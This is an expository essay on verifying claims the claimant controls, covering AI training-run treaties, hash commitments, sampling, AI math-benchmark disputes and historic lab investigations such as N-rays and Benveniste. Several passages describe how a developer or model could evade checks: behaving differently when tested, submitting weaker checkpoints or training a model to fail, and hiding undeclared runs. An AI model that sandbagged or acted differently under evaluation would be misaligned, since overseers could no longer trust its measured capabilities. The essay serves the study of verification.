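# Verifying unpublished experiments and AI training runs by inspection, records and technical proof

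## What is being verified and what counts as proof

Verification means checking whether a claim is true when the party making it controls most of the evidence. Scientists do it when a laboratory reports an effect that nobody else has seen, and arms inspectors do it when a government declares how much uranium it holds. More recently, researchers have begun to plan how to verify claims about AI training, such as a company's or state's claim that it trained a model in a certain way or trained none at all.

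The claimant is the person, company or state making the claim. The verifier is the outside party that has to judge it, and an observer is a verifier who is physically present during the work. A checkable record is one whose origin and integrity someone other than the claimant can test, such as a reading logged by the verifier's own instrument. A notebook that never left the claimant's possession usually does not qualify. The hardest disputes concern work that left no checkable record, and the central question is whether people who watched the work in person can make up for the missing record.

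### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim is that an effect exists, such as a material conducting electricity without resistance or a model solving a certain class of problem. Anyone with a sample of the material or access to the model can test the claim.

Verifying how a result was obtained is harder than verifying the result itself, because the result can be real even when the account of how it was obtained is false. For example, a model may score 90% on an exam because its developers trained it on the answers.

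Claims about a training run, the computation that sets an AI model's parameters from data, are a special case of this. They matter because proposed treaties attach consequences to them. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let parties carry out small training runs without oversight, but runs above a "Monitored Threshold" would need inspectors' approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. A party could then hide a breach by misreporting a run's size or method.

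The last kind of claim is that no other run took place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the difficulty of proving this as an asymmetric burden of proof. They note that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can show that it lacks one, or that no team anywhere in the country is doing a certain kind of work.

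Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it had to. For about twenty years the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, concentrated in practice on correctness. Its inspectors went to declared sites and measured declared material. In 1991 Iraq turned out to have a nuclear weapons programme that it had never declared. Laura Rockwood's *IAEA Safeguards* (2022) holds that the agency had always had the legal authority to look for undeclared material but had failed to use it. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls that a revisionist reading that dates from the aftermath of the Gulf War. Whichever reading of the agreements is right, inspectors can accurately check everything a state declares and still miss a large programme that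 it left out.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, carry the distinction over to computing. A verifier would have to confirm that declared runs happened as stated and that they complied with the rules. It would also have to confirm that nobody used a known data centre for undeclared work, and that no hidden data centre exists. A cheat needs only one gap, so the chance of catching him is roughly the chance at the weakest of these points. (Roughly, because he might also spread a violation thinly over several.)

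A verifier can partly establish completeness. Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it a verifier accounts for, the less remains for a secret run. If a site can do 100 units of work in a month and the verifier has confirmed 95, an undeclared run at that site used at most 5. This calculation misses chips made and installed in secret. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA (2022) promises "credible assurances" in its *Safeguards Glossary* and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

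### What happens in a training run

The AI models now in wide use each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is useless. In each training step, the developer's computers take a small batch of the training data, which for a language model is passages of text. The model predicts what comes next, and the computers measure how wrong the prediction was and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They then repeat the step with the next batch. The largest runs continue this way for several months on thousands of chips.

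During a training run, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's weights at that moment, mainly so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. It also logs the error at each step, the settings in use and any machine failures. These files are made for the developer's convenience, and a verifier can rely on them only if it can test them, for instance by recomputing parts of the run.

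The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, such as multiplying two numbers, counted in FLOP. A standard formula estimates this total from the size of the model and the amount of data. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, notes that a treaty could set its threshold in either unit. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so a thousand such chips reach roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and a hundred reach the same total in ten months. A limit on total FLOP treats the two projects alike, but a limit on speed might miss the slower one.

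Owners guard all of this closely. According to Baker and colleagues, a usable declaration would include the weights, the training data, the training code and some intermediate results. These are most of what an AI company has to sell, and anyone who copies the weights has the product without paying for the training run. Baker and colleagues think the location of data centres is less sensitive, since a competitor gains little from knowing it. Harack and colleagues are more concerned about disclosing locations, because a military that depends on its chips will not want an adversary to know where they all are.

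Secrecy also makes a refusal hard to interpret, because a claimant whose claim is true may still have a great deal of other information to protect. Harack and colleagues say that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. A treaty can still presume guilt from non-cooperation, as Baker and colleagues say nuclear practice does. That is a sensible way to discourage refusal, but it doesn't tell the verifier what is in the files.

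### Error, self-deception and fraud

Claims can be false for different reasons, and a check that detects one may miss another. Suppose a laboratory reports that a new coating makes batteries last 20% longer.

The claim may be an error, perhaps because the meter used on the coated batteries reads high. Repeating the experiment with the same meter would repeat the error, so the verifier needs a different meter, preferably in someone else's laboratory.

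The researcher may also be deceiving himself. He believes the coating works, so when a coated battery dies early he blames bad assembly and leaves it out, but when an uncoated one dies early he counts it. Every number in his notebook is accurate, so a better meter wouldn't help. The remedy is to have someone else label the batteries in code, so that he has to decide which ones to discard before he knows which are coated.

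A dishonest researcher could swap in fresh batteries at night. Coded labels won't prevent this if he or a friend holds the key to the code. The verifier has to control some part of the experiment, by choosing the batteries, sealing the room, keeping the key to the code or arriving unannounced.

An AI developer's reported results can mislead in several ways. A bug may let test questions leak into the training data. A team may try twenty ways of scoring its model and report the most flattering one, having convinced itself that this was always the fairest. A company may give an outside evaluator a different model from the one it sells.

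An observer is probably most useful against self-deception, since she can see researchers discard data and insist on labels. If a meter is faulty, she only sees honest people write down a wrong number. Someone committing fraud knows when she is coming and has had time to prepare, so it matters a great deal what else she can check.

### Tests, witnesses and records

Evidence for any of these claims comes from a test of the result, from a witness, or from a record. The IAEA uses all three. Under one of its standard documents, routine inspections may include auditing records, measuring and sampling the material, and checking operations at the plant.

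Testing the result requires the least trust in the claimant, and it may be enough when the claim is only that an effect exists. It provides much weaker evidence of what the claimant did. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier who examined only publicly available AI products would miss systems the developer never released, how it trained the released ones, and any special behaviour a dishonest developer had arranged for occasions that looked like a test.

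A witness can testify to how the work was done, but only for the hours she was present and only about what a person can see. Witnessing therefore suits a bench experiment that takes an afternoon better than a training run, which lasts for months on machines that look much the same whichever model they are training.

Records cover the hours when nobody was watching, and a verifier can use them later to investigate questions that nobody thought of at the time. Their weakness is that the claimant usually made them. The IAEA addresses this by combining records with direct observation in its "continuous inspection" of plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors witness key operations, record measurements and operating data, and verify the information. According to the IAEA glossary, this may not require an inspector to be in the plant all the time. Inspectors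 observe operations largely to make the records trustworthy, and verification then relies mostly on those records.

### Hashes and commitments

Hash functions take little computing power to run and make a claimant's own files more useful. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even the slightest change to the file gives an entirely different one. In SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash except by guessing.

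This lets a laboratory commit to data without revealing it. On Monday the laboratory records three temperatures, 20.1, 20.4 and 23.9, in a file, adds a long random string, and gives the verifier only the file's hash. The random string is needed because the file is so short that the verifier could otherwise hash every plausible set of temperatures until one matched. On Friday the laboratory hands over the file, and the verifier hashes it and checks that the result matches Monday's hash. If someone had changed 23.9 to 28.9 on Wednesday, the hashes would not match. The method works equally well for a checkpoint of many gigabytes, which the owner can commit to today and keep secret for as long as it likes.

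A match shows that the file has not changed since Monday, but not that the thermometer worked or that the laboratory took any measurements. The laboratory can commit to three invented temperatures as easily as to real ones. It can also commit to ten different files and later open only the one that suits it, unless the verifier keeps count of the commitments and insists on seeing them all.

A hash's value as proof therefore depends largely on who computes it and from what data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture, hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that the work it declared matches those hashes. Inventing a file would help the operator little, because the hashes come from data that actually entered or left the data centre. Finding undeclared computers is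 outside the proposal's scope and requires other methods.

Even an ordinary commitment constrains a forger if he has to make it before he learns which parts of the file the verifier will examine, because he can't repair the weak spots after the questions arrive. This constraint is stronger when the verifier examines more parts.

### How many items to check

Suppose a claimant hands over a long list of items (log entries, batches of data, sealed containers) and a fraction f of them is false. The chance that one item picked at random is true is 1 − f. The chance that n items picked at random are all true is about (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false item is about

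1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fraction f of items are faulty, the verifier needs n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f) checks, rounded up, to have a chance C of finding at least one faulty item. With f = 5% and C = 95%, this gives 58.4, so 59 checks. With f = 1%, it gives 298.07, so 299 checks, which matches the worked example in Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*. At that fault rate, 100 checks find a faulty item only about 63% of the time.

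| Share of items that are false | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 |

For 95% confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by f, the fraction of items that are false. The length of the list hardly matters once it is long. On a short list, the formula that allows repeat draws overstates the number of checks needed, because the verifier never draws the same item twice. If 5 items in 100 are false, that formula gives 59 checks, while the exact calculation, which PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling* uses to look for unacceptable patches on a surface, gives 45.

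The IAEA often accepts less than a 95% chance of detection. Its usual levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which would require 5, 14 and 45 checks at f = 5%. Even a 20% chance may deter a state that faces it at every inspection.

All these figures assume that the verifier recognises every false item it examines. The IAEA's definition of detection probability covers both selecting a false item and identifying it as false. If the verifier identifies only half of the false items it examines, f in the formula is halved, and 59 checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. Checks can also flag true items by mistake. If this happens with one true item in a hundred, 59 checks of an entirely honest list will raise at least one false alarm about 45% of the time, so a single flagged item justifies asking questions but little more.

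Finding no false entries in a random sample limits how much of a list could be false, but doesn't prove that all of it is true. A sampling standard from ASTM, the standards organisation, uses a result of zero to set an upper bound on the unknown share, at a stated confidence. After 59 clean checks, a verifier can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the list is false. This may be enough for a claim about average quality, but it helps very little where a single false item matters. If one entry among 10,000 conceals a forbidden run, 299 random checks have a 3% chance of including it.

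The verifier alone must choose the sample, after the claimant has committed to the list. The rule tests only the correctness of items on the list. A run that the claimant left off cannot be selected, however many items the verifier draws.

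## Testing a claimed result without seeing how it was obtained

The easiest way to check a claim is to set a task that the claimant can pass only if the claim is true. The claimant doesn't have to explain how he does it, so the test suits people who want to keep their methods secret. Mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy kept theirs secret because they challenged one another to problem contests, and losing could badly damage a career.

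### The cubic contest of 1535

Early in the sixteenth century Scipione dal Ferro, a lecturer in Bologna, found a rule for solving equations of the form x³ + px = q, in modern notation. He never published it, but his pupil Antonio Maria Fior knew it. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, who taught arithmetic in Venice. According to Tartaglia's account, translated in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, each man wrote thirty problems, left them sealed with a notary, and had forty or fifty days to solve the other's. History News Network adds that a contestant owed a lavish tavern dinner for every problem he failed to solve.

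All of Fior's problems came down to dal Ferro's equation. One asked for a number that gives 5 when added to its own cube. In modern form the rule is

x = ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) + q/2) − ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) − q/2)

and with p = 1 and q = 5 it gives about 1.516. Someone who has never seen the rule can check this answer in a minute: the cube of 1.516 is about 3.484, and the two numbers add up to 5. Tartaglia said that he solved all thirty problems in two hours. Fior solved none of Tartaglia's, which covered many kinds of algebra and geometry.

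The contest was good evidence that Tartaglia could solve this type of equation, but much weaker evidence that he had discovered the rule himself, since someone else who had learned it from dal Ferro could have told him. We have only Tartaglia's word that he solved the problems in two hours, and the sources disagree about the dates. Friedrich Katscher says he found the rule on 12 February, eight days before the answers were due. Tartaglia says he found it eight days before the two men were to collect the sealed problems, and Fior's list is dated 22 February. If Tartaglia is right, he had the rule before he saw any of the questions, which makes the two hours easier to believe.

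In January 1539 Girolamo Cardano, a physician in Milan, sent a bookseller to ask Tartaglia for the thirty problems with their solutions. Tartaglia refused, because one solved case would be enough for Cardano to work out the rule. His concern was reasonable, since an exact answer is a pattern of nested roots that reveals most of the rule. Answering Fior had carried little risk because Fior already knew the rule. A claimant facing a clever verifier who doesn't know the method might reasonably ask for a neutral judge who reports only which answers were right.

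Tartaglia gave in two months later, after Cardano swore to keep the method secret. (Cardano published it in 1545, crediting dal Ferro and Tartaglia.) Cardano soon got stuck on x³ = 9x + 10, where the matching formula requires the square root of 25 − 27, a negative number. Tartaglia replied that Cardano was using the wrong method, but did not offer a better one. Fior's problems could not have exposed this gap, because the number under the square root is always positive in equations of his type.

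### Anagrams and priority

A discoverer with no challenger could still use an anagram to prove that he had a result by a certain date. In 1610 Galileo sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler a string of 37 letters beginning "smaismrmil". He later rearranged them into a Latin sentence meaning "I have observed the highest planet [Saturn] to be threefold". Robert Hooke printed the letters "ceiiinosssttuv" in *A Description of Helioscopes* (1676). Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it.

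The anagrams were evidence that Galileo and Hooke had their sentences when they published the scrambled letters, but not that the sentences were true. Saturn is not threefold; Galileo had seen its rings, blurred by a weak telescope. Hooke's law is correct for moderate stretches, but people learned that by testing springs. Hooke also said in 1678 that he had found the law some eighteen years earlier, but the anagram is evidence only that he had it two years earlier.

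An anagram can also have more than one solution. Kepler rearranged the letters of one of Galileo's anagrams into a line of rough Latin about two moons of Mars. In principle, a discoverer could wait to see what turned out to be true and then choose the solution that fit, which a modern hash commitment prevents.

### How to set the test

A verifier who wants more than a date has to run something like Fior's contest, with a few improvements.

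1. The verifier chooses the problems and makes them varied enough to cover the whole claim, which Fior did not.
2. It keeps them secret until the test begins.
3. It fixes the pass mark and the number of attempts before anyone sees an answer. On a test of twenty questions with four options each, a person guessing at random gets eight or more right about one time in ten, but fifteen or more only about four times in a million.
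4. It runs the test itself or supervises it. For an AI model this includes deciding whether the model may search the web.
5. Someone independent of the claimant scores the answers, preferably without knowing whose they are.

AI companies often meet some of these conditions and not others. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. Outside mathematicians had set the questions and already had the solutions. But OpenAI, for one, ran its internal model on its own premises, and it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

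The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, comes closer to the full procedure. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small games that come without instructions. People can solve them, but they were nearly impossible for most models when the test came out in March 2026. For its verified scores, the foundation runs the models itself on games it has not published. It calls these games "semi-private", an accurate label because a company's servers receive them whenever the foundation tests a model that runs there.

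The scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. Both scores may be accurate, but if the verifier doesn't fix the harness in advance, the claimant can choose one after seeing the scores.

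### Who marks the olympiad papers

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, sets six new problems that no company can have trained its model on beforehand. Each answer must be a full proof, which somebody has to judge. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had earned 35 of the 42 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or outside help, and former medallists graded its answers anonymously. OpenAI published the solutions, so other mathematicians could mark them again. But the company ran the test internally, and nobody outside could confirm the conditions.

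Google DeepMind reported the same score that month, after the contest's official markers had graded its answers, which removed the doubt about marking. But Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said at the time that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped.

A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had marked its answers. It also said that the rules banned human intervention, which included choosing among several solutions the system had produced (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Neither company published how many attempts its system made.

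Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four other models and reported 42 points for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude did the marking, and one of the four models was Anthropic's. Someone outside the companies ran this test, but its marking is hard to rely on. The marking of the Chinese systems seems sound, but it is not known what happened on the companies' computers before they sent in their answers.

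### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In principle a reader can check a proof without knowing anything about its author, but few people can referee even one such paper quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field and found that only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

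The formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. About 42% of the main results have one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In Lean, the author has to supply enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to test every step against fixed rules of logic. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. Anyone can run the kernel on their own computer, so they can check the proof without relying on the author's honesty or competence.

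The verifier still has to check that the file adds no assumptions and never uses the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a step unproved. Software can search for both. (OpenAI had released Lean proofs of ten earlier results in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry".) It is harder to confirm that the statement in the file is the theorem the author claims to have proved, and the verifier needs someone who understands the definitions to do that.

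Even then, a Lean proof establishes the theorem, not the written argument published beside it. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an OpenAI model a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of its own.

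They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

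A Lean file doesn't reliably show who wrote it or how much it cost to produce. According to OpenAI's account of the August results, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company's model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. The kernel would accept the same files if a team of mathematicians had written them. OpenAI put the computing cost at roughly $2,000. That was apparently for all ten problems together, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, took it to be the cost of each, and checking the proofs can't show which reading is right.

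Testing the result also can't settle a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the allegation is true.

OpenAI published some information about how it obtained the October results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an average computing cost equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. AGMAI, a mathematicians' advisory group that OpenAI had consulted, asked for the prompts, the model's name and the time taken for each result in *Responsible Release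 of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Full disclosure would help, but it would still be the company's own account.

### Chosen successes and leaked answers

If a model has a one in ten chance of solving each problem of a certain kind, it will solve at least one of twenty such problems 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If a company publishes only the success, the solution is genuine, but readers will probably overestimate the model.

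OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one of them, OpenAI published solutions to about 9% of the problems. The true success rate may be higher, because OpenAI released only the results it judged significant. AGMAI had asked companies to report how many problems of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve, and how they chose the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the failed problems themselves published. Outsiders could then judge whether they were harder than the solved ones.

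The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the October questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had come up with them, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. If so, the selection may be skewed towards questions the model can answer.

Answers can also leak, sometimes without the claimant noticing. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that the model had instead found ten existing papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". Answers can also leak during a verifier's own test. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the evaluator found that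 one version of the model searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems he had set. A verifier can avoid this by using new problems, or by cutting off the model's web access, provided that the model didn't see the answers in training.

### Claims that no test can reach

Tartaglia could keep his rule secret and still face a test, because the rule produced answers that others could check. Some results produce no such answers. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders can't set problems that only someone with this proof could solve, so until they see it they have only the announcement. Publishing a hash of the file would at least let OpenAI show later that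 the file existed when the hash was published.

Testing a model also usually can't verify a company's claims about how it trained the model, or that it trained no others. Two models may get the same score even if one company stayed within a computing limit and the other used ten times that amount. Even a low score proves little, since a company that gains from looking weak can submit an older checkpoint or train the model to fail.

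## Watching the work: laboratory visits that settled a claim

Some results appear only in the claimant's own laboratory. When outsiders try the method and get nothing, the claimant says they lack the skill or the right equipment. To investigate further, a verifier has to be in the room while the claimant does the experiment, and should preferably interfere with it.

### N-rays, 1904

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. He detected the rays by eye in a dark room, where a small spark or a line of phosphorescent paint seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. According to Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, scientists published at least thirty papers confirming the discovery in less than a year. Others, including the German physicists Heinrich Rubens and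 Otto Lummer, tried to reproduce the effect and failed.

Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, spent at least three hours in the laboratory in September 1904 and described the visit in *The n-Rays* (Wood, 1904). His hosts first showed him the spark, which they said changed in brightness when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him that his eyes weren't sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the screen and call out when his hand was in the way. They never got it right, and while he held his hand still, they reported that the screen kept turning bright and dark.

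The next experiment used an aluminium prism that, on Blondlot's theory, bent the rays and spread them into a spectrum. An observer located the bright bands by moving a thin line of luminous paint along with a fine screw. The hosts claimed to notice shifts of less than a tenth of a millimetre, even though the slit that let the rays in was two or three millimetres wide. Wood found this odd, and they told him it was one of the astounding properties of the rays. In the dark, he took the prism away. The bands stayed where they had been. (The American Physical Society's account, APS's *Robert Wood debunks N-rays*, adds that he asked Blondlot to repeat the reading after removing it.)

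Wood also tested his hosts openly, placing the prism with its edge to the left or the right and asking them to work out which. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue. In another demonstration, his host found a dimly lit clock easier to read with a steel file held near the eyes. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and his host found the clock just as easy to read.

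The three wrong answers count against these men because they claimed to locate the bands to within a tenth of a millimetre, and anyone who can do that should be able to tell which way the prism is facing. The same answers would be weak evidence against someone who claimed only a slight sensitivity, since a person guessing at random gets all three wrong one time in eight. Removing the prism was an even better test because nothing else could have bent the rays, so the bands should have disappeared.

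The laboratory had also recorded the claimed effect in photographs, and Wood watched one being made. The experimenter exposed two images, one with N-rays and one without, alternating every five seconds. The experimenter shifted the plate by hand and knew which image was supposed to be brighter. An extra quarter of a second each time would have given one image 5% more light. Wood estimated that the spark's brightness also varied by about 25%. He proposed a better test using two sealed aluminium screens, one containing wet paper, which supposedly blocked N-rays, and the other containing dry paper. One person would choose the screen for each exposure and record the choice, and another would take a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place.

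Hines, citing the historian M. Nye, says the French Academy of Sciences received only one more paper confirming the rays in the following years. Blondlot kept looking for them after he retired in 1909. Readers had only Wood's word for what happened in the dark room, but his account agreed with other laboratories' failures to detect the rays, and any scientist who still believed in them could repeat his tests in an afternoon.

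### Benveniste's diluted antibodies, 1988

Jacques Benveniste, a French immunologist, worked with basophils, white blood cells that release granules when they meet a certain antibody. In June 1988 his group reported in *Nature* that the cells still reacted after the researchers diluted the antibody until none was left. If a litre of solution starts with 6 × 10²³ molecules, diluting it a hundredfold 13 times leaves an average of about 0.006 molecules per litre, and Benveniste's group diluted the antibody well beyond that.

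*Nature* published the paper on the understanding that its investigators would watch the experiment being repeated. The investigators were John Maddox, the journal's editor and a physicist by training; James Randi, a magician known for exposing psychics; and Walter Stewart, whom Time called a freelance fraud sleuth at the US National Institutes of Health. They watched the experiment seven times and went through five years of laboratory records, according to Omni (1989).

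The first four runs went fairly well for Benveniste. He then invited the visitors to design a double-blind procedure, in which the people handling and counting the cells don't know which tubes contain the antibody. The visitors shuffled and coded the samples. Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory* reports that they wrapped the key to the code in tinfoil, sealed it in an envelope and stuck it to the ceiling, where the laboratory's staff couldn't read it. Someone also watched Randi because of his skill at sleight of hand. Before the visitors revealed the full results, they asked whether anyone had complaints about the procedure, and nobody did.

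All three double-blind runs failed. Science Frontiers counts all four earlier runs as successes, but another account counts only three, which changes how much the comparison proves. If blinding made no difference and four of the seven runs were bound to succeed, the chance that the three failures would be exactly the three double-blind runs is 1 in 35, or about 3%. If only three runs were bound to succeed, the chance that all three double-blind runs would be among the four failures is 4 in 35, or about 11%. Neither figure is low enough to settle a question about the laws of chemistry, but the claim was extremely unlikely to begin with, so most scientists didn't need much more evidence.

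The visitors had found another sign of bias in the open runs. Technicians counted cells under a microscope, and such counts vary by chance. If a sample averages about 80 cells per count, two counts will typically differ by about ten. The repeated counts in Benveniste's laboratory agreed more closely than chance variation would produce. A technician who remembers the first count may unintentionally judge doubtful cells in the second so that the numbers match. The team concluded that the laboratory's staff had deceived themselves and did not allege fraud.

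Benveniste rejected the result and objected to the visitors. He pointed out that none of the three had any experience in immunology (Science Frontiers, 1988). He called the visit a "masquerade" and said that the team had put his staff under intense psychological pressure. Randi had performed magic tricks during one crucial test, which probably added to the tension.

The complaint about expertise is weak because Benveniste's own staff did the biology, and the visitors didn't need to know much immunology to relabel tubes. The complaint about pressure is harder to dismiss, since the coded runs came last, when everybody was presumably more tired and upset. The visitors could have reduced this problem by mixing open and coded runs in random order. Dutch and British groups later failed to reproduce the effect under calmer conditions, although Benveniste said the British group had not followed his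 method.

### The recorded signal

Benveniste came to believe that the activity in his dilutions was an electromagnetic signal. He claimed that he could record it on a computer, send it over the internet and play it back to plain water, which would then act like the original substance. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked Wayne Jonas, a researcher interested in homeopathy, to assemble a team to test this. Ives, a member of the team, describes the work in *Evaluating Unusual Claims and Devices Using a Team Approach*. The team also included an engineer, a blood specialist, a statistician who was also a trained magician, and a conflict resolution specialist whose job was to make sure the two sides understood each other.

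This time the team ran the test in its own laboratory, with a robot it had bought from Benveniste's company and his people had set up. The test used thrombin and fibrinogen, which form a clot when mixed. Benveniste said that playing the recorded signal of a clotting inhibitor to the thrombin would slow the clotting.

In each experiment the robot exposed fresh vials of thrombin for ten minutes to the inhibitor's signal, to a signal recorded from plain water, or to no signal, and ran each condition twice. A computer chose the order, and the operator didn't learn it until the data had been collected. The team had decided beforehand how to interpret each outcome. Benveniste's claim would gain support if the inhibitor's signal slowed clotting while the water signal and no signal gave the same result. If all three conditions differed, the team would conclude that the equipment was having some effect,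 but not the one he claimed. If none differed, they would conclude that there was no effect.

Benveniste's team ran 21 pilot experiments. Clotting was 21% to 28% slower with the inhibitor's signal, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect appeared only when one member of his team operated the robot. After the visitors went home, four of the American investigators ran 22 more experiments and saw no effect in any of them. Earlier runs without signals had been so consistent that, by the team's calculation, four experiments were enough to detect a 20% change.

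Ives reports that DARPA lost interest. In 2006 the team published its conclusion that it had found no replicable effects. The machine evidently didn't work by itself, but the experiments didn't show why the pilot had succeeded. The operator may have made a systematic error that the blinding failed to prevent, or somehow learned the order. Ives thought it a serious possibility that some people affect the machine directly, and he planned to film operators and place shields between them and the robot. The most useful experiment would have been to bring the same operator back, with cameras running and someone else loading the vials.

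### The STAP cells, 2014

In January 2014 Haruko Obokata, a biologist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and her colleagues reported that a short acid bath could make ordinary mouse cells pluripotent, or able to develop into almost any kind of tissue. They called this STAP, for stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result, and investigators found misconduct in the handling of the data. In July, *Nature* retracted the two papers that reported the effect. RIKEN nevertheless let Obokata try again between 14 July and 30 November to find out whether it existed.

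Shinichi Aizawa, who supervised the attempt, reports in *Results of an attempt to reproduce the STAP phenomenon* (2016) that RIKEN put Obokata in a new laboratory with new instruments and fresh chemicals, and allowed her to work only in designated rooms. She did some preliminary experiments without supervision and the formal ones in front of expert witnesses. She treated the cells, grew them into small clusters and looked at the clusters under a microscope. Other members of the team did all the later analysis.

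The mice carried a gene that makes cells glow green when they become pluripotent. Obokata did 48 experiments with acid-treated cells and found about ten green clusters for every million cells, a tenth of the number in the original papers. She did 18 with untreated cells and found none. So the treatment made some cells glow, but dying cells can glow too. Most of the green clusters also glowed red, which suggested that the green didn't come from the gene.

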